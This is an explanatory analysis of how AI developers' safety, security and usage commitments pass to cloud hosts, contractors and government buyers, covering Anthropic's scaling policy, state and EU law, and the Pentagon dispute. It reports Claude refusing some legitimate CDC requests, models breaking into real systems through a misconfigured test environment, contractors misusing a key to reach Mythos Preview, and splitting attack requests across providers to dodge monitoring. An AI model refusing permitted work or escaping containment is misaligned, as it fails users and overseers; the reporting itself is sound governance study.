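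The risk grows as a vague term moves down a chain. Alder can ask the contracting officer what the term means, but Elm can only ask Alder. If Elm is cautious, it might adjust its model to fit its guess about what the government wants, and its other customers may use the same model.

According to Zava, the formal rulemaking was still to come as of late November. Until that is complete, the GSA can amend or withdraw the clause about as easily as it issued it.

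### Section 1513 of the defence act

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The section covers model weights and source code as well as finished systems. The risks it lists include insiders, tampering, theft and the poisoning of training data.

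It is meant for companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI, not only the firm that sells the final product. It also calls for particular attention to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are likely to want most. That is much closer to the security part of a developer's safety framework than anything in the GSA's clause.

But the section instructs the department and doesn't directly bind developers or hosts. The department could enforce the standards against suppliers once it put them into its contracts, most naturally through a DFARS clause. The law required the department to update Congress on its progress by mid-June 2026. The department does not appear to have issued a DFARS clause to carry out the section.

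The suspension of outside assessment makes the task harder, because Congress expected the framework to build on existing programmes such as CMMC. The department could still write strict standards for model weights, but for now it would have to rely mostly on companies' own statements that they meet them.

The drafters will also have to choose how far down the supply chain the duties apply. If they copy the Pentagon's existing cloud rule, the duties would stop at the developer's host. The clause would not cover a company that guards the weights but never handles government data if they use the GSA's definition of a subcontractor.

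## Do developers' safety commitments reach the companies that train and host their models?

Governments have not yet put security standards for model weights into their contracts, so the main public promises to protect weights are those in developers' safety frameworks. A developer can keep such a promise by itself only if nobody else holds the weights, but most leading developers run at least some of their models on other companies' machines.

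### Who holds the weights

In February 2026 Anthropic published a list of its models and where it served them. Customers could reach its main commercial models directly or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A separate family, Claude Gov, refused fewer national-security requests and ran on the clouds Amazon operates for secret and top-secret work. All Claude Gov users needed a security clearance, but Anthropic didn't monitor how they used it.

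OpenAI has announced agreements to use computers run by Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, in addition to the campus it leases from SB Energy. xAI built its own site in Memphis but has also offered its Grok models through Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds. Meta owns large data centres and rents more capacity from CoreWeave. Google DeepMind depends least on outsiders, because its parent company runs the machines. However, Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs in customers' own data centres.

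These arrangements give the other company different amounts of control. A landlord that leases out only a building may never touch the servers inside, while a cloud host usually owns them and employs the technicians who maintain them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own AI models, so a developer that uses their clouds is trusting a competitor with its models.

Some frameworks leave the host's position unclear. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to stop motivated thieves without state backing. Neither statement makes clear whether a host's own staff count among the possible thieves, or what the developer must get the host to promise. Anthropic did address partners explicitly, and a critic then publicly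 tested its wording.

### Anthropic's promise about partners' machines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 2.1, from March 2025, defined a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

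To show that it met this standard, Anthropic had to identify the threats, put suitable controls in place and plan audits. It also had to document how its models would meet those criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept this requirement.

The requirement to "document" was stronger than it sounds, because the document had to explain how the models would meet the standard. If Anthropic couldn't show that they did, it would have to restrict deployment and further scaling and, as a last resort, delete the weights. So if a host refused to provide adequate security, Anthropic should have kept its models off that host's machines.

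The policy didn't bind the host or list terms that Anthropic must put into a hosting contract. Its closest provision required the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, to review major contracts for consistency with it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company first applied the standard to a model, comes closer to a flow-down. Anthropic writes in one line that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and lists nine, including multi-factor login, penetration testing, audit logs and protection against insider threats. The list may be incomplete, but it omits limits on how fast data can leave a secure system, which Anthropic presented as one of its main new measures.

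Anthropic evidently had in mind a trigger and a set of duties for its partners. The report doesn't show whether those duties appear in a contract, whether the host must pass them on to the firms that maintain its machines, who inspects the host, or what Anthropic can do if the host doesn't comply. It also doesn't define "equivalent", just as the Pentagon's cloud rule didn't before the 2023 memorandum on FedRAMP.

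The report is more specific about misuse. The filters that block dangerous biological answers were supposed to work consistently in every environment, with the same rules on who could be exempt. Offline monitoring also covered every environment, with "some technical implementation differences". A developer can build such filters into the service it supplies, so these promises depend less on the host's conduct than a promise about who can enter a server room does.

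### The change of May 2025

Anthropic's security standard covered attackers including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees", though a footnote on employees limited the promise.

In the March version, the footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic still promised to guard against an engineer who stole the weights for money. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic rewrote the footnote to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic classed insiders without such access as "basic" and still promised to guard against them.

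"Sophisticated" therefore referred to a person's permissions rather than their skill, so even a careless engineer with the right permissions counted. The new wording left out the people best placed to take the weights.

Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its history of the policy. The company made the change in the same month that it declared ASL-3 in effect, so it is natural to suspect that Anthropic narrowed the promise because it couldn't otherwise keep it.

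The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a different reason. The company's main worry about weapons was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to do so by bypassing the model's filters than by stealing the weights. It argued that the few employees capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. Its other main worry at this level was that AI systems would sabotage research inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

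That is a reasonable argument about probabilities, though a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. But the argument concerns a small number of Anthropic's own employees, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic could safely exclude staff at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, if the new footnote excluded them.

### The dispute over Amazon, Google and Microsoft

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic wasn't keeping its security promise at the companies that host its models. Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would also host them. Habryka had sent Anthropic much the same argument one or two months earlier.

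In its policy, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies hosting its models. Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights sat in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at a host ordered a theft, the host's own staff would have physical access to the machines. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be able to stop them and was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

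The standard's one other exclusion that might have helped Anthropic covered about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to devise new kinds of attack. Habryka replied that a host wouldn't need a new kind of attack, and that any list long enough to include Amazon and Google would have well over ten entries.

He thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing, not that its choice of hosts was especially reckless.

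Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for cloud hosts, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka accepted that Anthropic was keeping its promise if the protections would stop a host's executives, but he was sceptical with only Clinton's word to go on. According to Habryka, Clinton then told him briefly that the May change dealt with his concerns.

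Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the threat Habryka described was "out of scope for our RSP" because the May change had excluded sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft at the current level of AI.

The two replies are compatible, but together they give a weaker assurance than Clinton's alone. Extending ASL-3 to every host also extends its exclusions. If the standard does not cover a host's executives, Anthropic could comply with it in every data centre and still have no defence against them.

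#### Who is an insider?

The answer then depended on whether a host's staff are "insiders". Habryka took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors too. Karnofsky thought it naturally covered anyone with authorised access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Habryka estimated that if the footnote covered everyone who could reach the relevant systems, it excluded some 2,000–3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50–100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to the weights. He later explained that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems instead. He thought the standard did cover a host's employee who could reach the machines without that authorisation, and he had the impression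 that Anthropic was well protected against such people. But he said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

The table shows whom the May 2025 standard covered on each reading, if the person tried to steal the weights for a rival company.

| Person | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders include anyone with access to the systems | Insiders include anyone authorised to access the weights |
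|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host's engineer authorised to handle the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host's technician who can reach the machines but has no authorisation | Covered | Excluded | Covered |

The first reading is Habryka's and the last is Karnofsky's. If hosts' staff count as insiders at all, the middle reading is the closest to the footnote's wording.

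Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote depends on the words "internal employees", the published reason for the change is about employees, and the policy covered partners under a separate heading. Security specialists do often use "insider" more broadly, as Karnofsky maintained, but a company that wanted to exclude the staff of three of the world's largest firms could have said so. Habryka suggested saying so explicitly, choosing another word, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky agreed to push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

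Habryka didn't establish that Anthropic had broken its promise. He reasoned from the regions where Claude was on sale and from what data centres normally do. Anthropic may have negotiated stronger protections than an ordinary customer gets, and the people who knew whether it had couldn't tell him.

In a contract dispute, a judge or arbitrator would decide what "insider" means, and might well interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Under the RSP, Anthropic's own chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer decided how to resolve unintentional ambiguities, and the company aimed to clear them up in the next update.

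### What version 3 changed

The next update, version 3.0 in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the new version separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group, moved security strong enough to stop state-level thieves to the second, and dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

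Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would dislike the move away from "hard commitments". Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

The requirement about partners' environments also disappeared, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no equivalent. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which in 2025 included the controls it expected of partners, so that expectation may survive. But the specifics may change, and the policy no longer mentions partners' machines. The officer still reviews major contracts.

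The new version also leaves unclear who counts as an insider. Anthropic's February 2026 report, released with version 3.0, repeats the exclusion of sophisticated insiders and the definition from 2025, and doesn't mention hosts' staff. One of version 3.4's industry-wide recommendations refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which suggests that the word covers people besides employees but doesn't specify which people.

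Another recommendation bears directly on Habryka's worry. Anthropic thinks developers of models that could automate AI research should defend the weights against the strongest plausible attackers, except any attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If Google and Anthropic were both under such a regime, Anthropic could host its models with Google without having to guard against Google. The exception is sensible if the main danger is a reckless company getting the weights, but no such regime exists yet.

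### Contractors who help to train the models

Besides using outside hosts, developers hire firms whose workers write, rate and label training material. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its safeguards had failed to reach these workers for nearly a year.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is, reports that the filters that block dangerous biological answers were off for all traffic from these firms from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. During that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that employed them, had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

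Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, in which the company found no worrying misuse. Anthropic also reasoned that getting serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations. That argument is less reassuring given that 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, which leaves plenty of room for repeated conversations.

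The setting was Anthropic's own, so a better contract wouldn't have prevented this failure. The failure began in the same month that Anthropic described its filters as consistent across partners' environments. That may have been true of the hosts it was describing, but the company hadn't noticed that another group of outsiders was using its models without the filters.

In a second incident, a few contractors at labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any model weights.

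Companies that test models can also cause security incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems, and attributes them to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, so the third party's setup was one of the few things keeping the models contained.

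### A promise nobody outside can check

To its credit, Anthropic disclosed these failures itself, but the public knows far less about its hosts. ai.rud.is reports that the August document lists ten controls that protect the weights, but Anthropic blacked out the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. It also reports that the company expects security to get harder as it adds computers at providers whose security varies in maturity. Some hosts are therefore less secure than others, but customers can't find out which ones.

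Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of weaknesses would help thieves, but not every term in a hosting contract needs to be secret. Anthropic could reveal whether its hosts have agreed to the nine controls, whether they must bind their own contractors and whether an independent assessor has checked them, without describing how their security works in detail. Clinton may have been right that the protections covered every host. But the contracts governing the hosts' conduct were confidential, so readers had to trust his statement, and neither he nor Habryka could prove his case.

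Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets the company redact its public reports to comply with "contractual obligations with third parties", so a host that insists on confidentiality can keep its part of the arrangement out of public view. An outside reviewer would see more, because Anthropic may withhold from a reviewer only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. But a review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model able to automate AI research, or if the trust that helps to govern Anthropic asks for one. The policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but this check does not cover whether the weights are safe.

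### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A large developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". That wording covers a host's technician, whether or not the technician counts as an insider. But the law only requires the developer to describe its own approach and follow it. A developer could write that it doesn't defend against hosts' staff and still comply.

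SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If such a developer claimed that its framework's protections covered every host, knowing that they didn't, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The lawsuit could bring the hosting contract before a court. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, so a customer harmed by a false statement would have to sue under another law.

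Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) isn't automatically a breach of SB 53. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, so a false claim in the RSP could still violate the law.

The law imposes no duties on companies for hosting other developers' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may count as large developers because of models they train themselves, but their frameworks then need to cover only those models. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who might be training the most powerful models and to be able to shut down those customers' computing.

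Suppose a technician at Cedar, the cloud host, copies the weights of Elm's model and sells them, and nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so Elm wouldn't have to tell the state. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter federal rule, under which any unauthorised removal of weights would count as an incident regardless of the consequences. If another Cedar employee knew about the theft, SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers wouldn't cover them either, because it applies to developers' employees who work on serious safety risks. In the defence cases, the people who exposed wrongdoing usually worked for the company at fault.

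Another gap affects labelling firms and outside testers. California doesn't count giving a company access to a model as deployment if the access is mainly for helping to develop or evaluate the model. The developer therefore needn't publish the safety information that it must release before offering a model to customers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed between its sponsors and the governor, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Like California's law, it places its main duties on developers, so a developer may learn of a problem late if its host is slow to report it, regardless of the developer's own deadline.

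### The EU code of practice

European law comes closer to making developers responsible for their hosts. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Another company often owns that infrastructure, but the company that chose the host is responsible for its security, as under the Pentagon's cloud rule.

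The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet this duty. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must state which attackers it aims to stop, including insiders. It must keep a register of every device and location where it stores the weights, which would have to include a host's data centres. It must also vet employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights. Because the insider rule covers contractors, it is broader than Habryka's reading of the RSP, but the code doesn't settle whether a host's technician is a contractor of the developer.

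Under the code, the developer should also send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. In the example, Elm would have to report the theft by Cedar's technician. But the five days start only when Elm finds out, and the code doesn't require Cedar to tell Elm, so Elm needs a term in its hosting contract that does.

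Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it. Amazon and Microsoft signed as developers of their own models, so their signatures don't commit them to protect other developers' models.

The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud hosts to manage security risks and report significant incidents to national authorities. The same rules apply whether a machine holds a supermarket's accounts or the weights of a leading AI model, so a host can comply without having seen the safety framework of the developer whose model it runs.

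## What usage rules bind the companies and agencies that deploy the models?

Developers publish usage policies for their customers, but they disclose little about what the companies that host a model must do to protect it. The usage policies already pass from one company to the next through terms that work much like a flow-down clause.

### From Anthropic to a hospital

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its Claude models, including customers who buy through "cloud providers and authorized resellers" and people who use other companies' products built on Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

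The policy bans uses such as designing weapons and tracking people without their consent. It also imposes duties. For example, if someone uses Claude to recommend changing a patient's medication, a qualified person must review the advice before the patient relies on it, and the patient must be told that AI helped produce it.

Suppose a company called Alder builds a tool that drafts medication advice and sells it to a hospital. Alder gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers.

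Alder pays AWS, which runs the model on its machines. But AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller, so Alder accepts Anthropic's terms, which include the usage policy. Anthropic therefore doesn't depend on AWS to pass the policy on. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, and it adds each model's licence to the AWS terms.

Alder has to follow AWS's rules too. AWS's service terms (2026) make customers responsible for following its responsible AI policy, even when they use another company's model. Under that policy, AWS (2025) forbids customers to "use, or facilitate or allow others to use" its AI services for purposes such as intentional deception.

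The next step is from Alder to the hospital. Anthropic's Bedrock terms provide that "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance" with the policy. The hospital hasn't signed those terms, so under the privity rule Anthropic normally can't sue it for breach of contract. But if the hospital's doctors skip the required review, Anthropic can suspend Alder. Alder must also defend Anthropic if an outsider sues over a user's violation, and the terms' cap on damages, a year's fees, doesn't apply to that duty. Alder therefore has a strong reason to write the policy into its contract with the hospital, although this provision doesn't require it to.

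In its earlier terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required customers only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own users complied. The Bedrock terms contain no such qualification. In 2026, by contrast, the General Services Administration reduced a contractor's responsibility for its AI suppliers to best efforts.

Alder's chain still has two weaknesses. First, Alder must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how it uses Claude, but the hospital has the information about medication reviews, so Alder needs its own right to ask for it. Second, Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. If Alder copies today's policy into a three-year hospital contract, the copy may soon be out of date. A contract that refers to the policy as Anthropic amends it would be safer, though the hospital would then be accepting rules it hasn't seen.

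### Who watches for misuse

Selling through a cloud company also changes who can notice a violation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in April 2026 automated classifiers checked Bedrock traffic for harmful content, but nobody at AWS read the traffic and Bedrock didn't store it. Model developers might receive anonymised statistics. Under an earlier version of its Bedrock terms, Anthropic also received notices about a customer's volume of use and any harmful content, but not the content itself.

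In June, when it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. The requirement applies on every platform that offers them, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* states, "These policies follow the model." Anthropic added the requirement because some attacks are visible only across many requests, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through.

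At first, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By October AWS had replaced that arrangement. Under AWS's *Data retention*, the content stays with AWS, and AWS staff do the human review that Anthropic requires "as a condition of access".

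This is a rare public example of a developer's safety measure imposing work on a host. Anthropic could require it because AWS wanted to sell the model.

OpenAI's models on Bedrock come with lighter monitoring than Claude Fable 5.1. The table compares them under the standard arrangements in early November 2026, as described by Anthropic and in the later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It excludes OpenAI's open-weight models.

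| | Fable 5.1 bought from Anthropic | Fable 5.1 through Bedrock | OpenAI models through Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic kept for about 30 days | All | All | Only what a classifier flags |
| Checks on that traffic | Automated, with possible review by Anthropic staff | Automated, with possible review by AWS staff | Automated |
| Can the developer read it? | Yes, if flagged | No | No |
| Can AWS suspend the customer? | No | Yes | Yes |

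If a classifier misses every request in an attack on an OpenAI model, AWS keeps nothing that would let it spot the pattern later, whereas with Fable 5.1 it has the whole month's traffic. But OpenAI's approach exposes much less of its customers' confidential material, and most of those customers are presumably doing nothing wrong.

When AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation. It can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. Anthropic's terms also let it suspend Bedrock customers, but it can't read their conversations, so it would usually need AWS to alert it. According to a copy of AWS's terms kept by ConductAtlas, AWS may share information about a customer's use with the model's developer, but not the customer's content.

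Unlike in a direct sale, Anthropic can't judge doubtful cases itself. AWS's reviewers have to decide whether a conversation breaks another company's policy. A careful attacker could also split its requests between Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Because Google also keeps retained data in its own cloud, each company might see only a third of the attack and find it harmless. Anthropic handles the retained data itself under another service, Claude Platform on AWS, but customers choose which service to buy.

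### What large customers negotiated

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected to the 30-day rule. A bank that lets Anthropic hold its data has to add Anthropic to its list of trusted vendors, notify its customers and update contracts. Data-protection duties like those the hospital in Vienna owed its patients discourage adding vendors, but misuse monitoring works best when one company can see everything.

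Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company offered in September 2026. More than 100 customers, including large US banks, helped develop it. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send warnings straight to the customer, without an Anthropic employee having to review them. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

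Warning the customer should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is a poor check when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the misuser. Anthropic limits the programme to eligible organisations, which are still subject to its usage policy and real-time filters.

The compromise also leaves a temporary gap, because eligible customers can use these models with no retention while Anthropic phases in the system. On Bedrock, this exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 runs until the end of 2026.

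### Evidence of enforcement

It is hard to tell how often anyone enforces these rules through a cloud marketplace. AWS describes its power to suspend customers but not how many it has suspended. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including the theft of business customers' login details, but doesn't separate direct customers from those who buy access through a cloud provider.

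Built-in filters apply without anyone having to read a policy, and their effects are easier to see than those of contract terms. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

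Filters and policies do little if someone gets in through a partner. In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group had been using it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group found the model partly by using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

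The report is well supported. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating access through a vendor's environment, and had found no evidence that the access extended further. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), records that Anthropic later reported revoking the access. This was probably the incident described in Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which contractors at labelling firms misused a key for about two weeks.

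The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. But it got in through a contractor, even though Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully. A usage policy could have governed what the approved partners did with the model, but keeping the group out depended on the vendor's control over its own staff and logins.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Alder has little choice about Anthropic's terms because it needs the model more than Anthropic needs its business. The Pentagon had more bargaining power, and in 2026 it tried to remove Anthropic's remaining usage limits.

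US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, mostly through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy those partners accepted was already looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

The California court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see how the military used the model, so it would have learned that an officer had broken the rules only if somebody told it. Software scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

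In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

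Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to act lawfully wouldn't protect Americans enough. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, according to Anthropic's undisputed account. But he said the department had other suppliers that had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon has good reason to buy from another supplier, because the military already answers to Congress and the courts, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier's view of which lawful operations are acceptable.

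Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March.

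### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California in March. She did so again in a final judgment on 27 August.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government's written case, a four-page memorandum, relied on the idea that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door. The government's lawyers backed away from this idea and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. The judge also found the Pentagon's conduct inconsistent. It had threatened to treat Claude as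 essential to national security a few days before calling Anthropic a threat, and it was still discussing work with the company on Mythos.

In Washington, a federal appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation made under the second statute. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised.

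The two courts considered different laws, and their views of the risk that Anthropic would sabotage its model conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic can't alter a copy of Claude that the military already has, but it decides how to train the next version. The courts differed on how much evidence the government needs before it may act on that risk. The California judge found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the Washington majority left the balancing of such risks to the defence secretary.

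For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Terms that travel up the chain

A seller's bargaining power determines what it can impose through a usage policy. Anthropic could make AWS review customers' conversations, and it can suspend Alder if a hospital breaks the policy. The banks had enough leverage to change who holds the monitoring data, but they still have to follow the policy. The Pentagon wanted the remaining limits removed and, when Anthropic refused, had the power to exclude it from a whole market.

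The Pentagon's demand would also have freed every contractor and subcontractor using Claude for the department from Anthropic's two limits. A reseller can't grant such rights unless the developer has granted them first, so the buyer's term has to pass up the chain to the developer. The designation instead imposes obligations down the chain. If Alder writes software for the Navy and Birch supplies a module that relies on Claude, Alder now has to find that out and have Birch replace it.

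The dispute also suggests that limits still matter when nobody can enforce them technically. The Pentagon could have signed Anthropic's terms and ignored them with little chance of discovery. Instead it fought them hard, which suggests it expected its own officials and lawyers to take them seriously, although it may also have objected on principle to a supplier setting any limits.

Anthropic's current usage policy still allows special contracts for government customers, with restrictions tailored to their public mission and legal powers. Anthropic will sign one only if the restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment", a decision the Pentagon refused to let the company make.

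## Could AI safety commitments be written to flow down, and would they hold?

A usage policy is easy to pass from one company to the next because any customer can obey a rule such as a ban on designing weapons. A safety framework is harder to pass on, since it combines work that a partner can do with judgements that only the developer can make.

### What a partner can do

Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to add certain protections or hold a model back if it can do something dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of a model that could guide a novice in making a chemical or biological weapon.

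A cloud provider can't judge whether the condition that triggers a safety commitment has been met. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what cloud providers can learn about their customers. From billing records and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing the work takes. But without seeing the customer's code and data, it can't tell what the customer trained the model on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

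Much of the "then" part, by contrast, happens on partners' machines. The table shows what Elm, the AI developer from the earlier examples, could ask of four kinds of partner.

| Commitment | Training host | Serving host | Reseller | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights | Yes | Yes | Only if it holds a copy | Only if it holds a copy |
| Record who has access | Yes | Yes | Its staff and customers | Its staff |
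| Report incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor for misuse | Little to monitor before release | Yes | Its customers | Its staff |
| Stop the model on request | Halts the training run | Shuts the model down | Cuts off its customers | Ends the test |
| Judge dangerous capabilities | No | No | No | Supplies evidence only |
| Decide on release | No | No | No | No |

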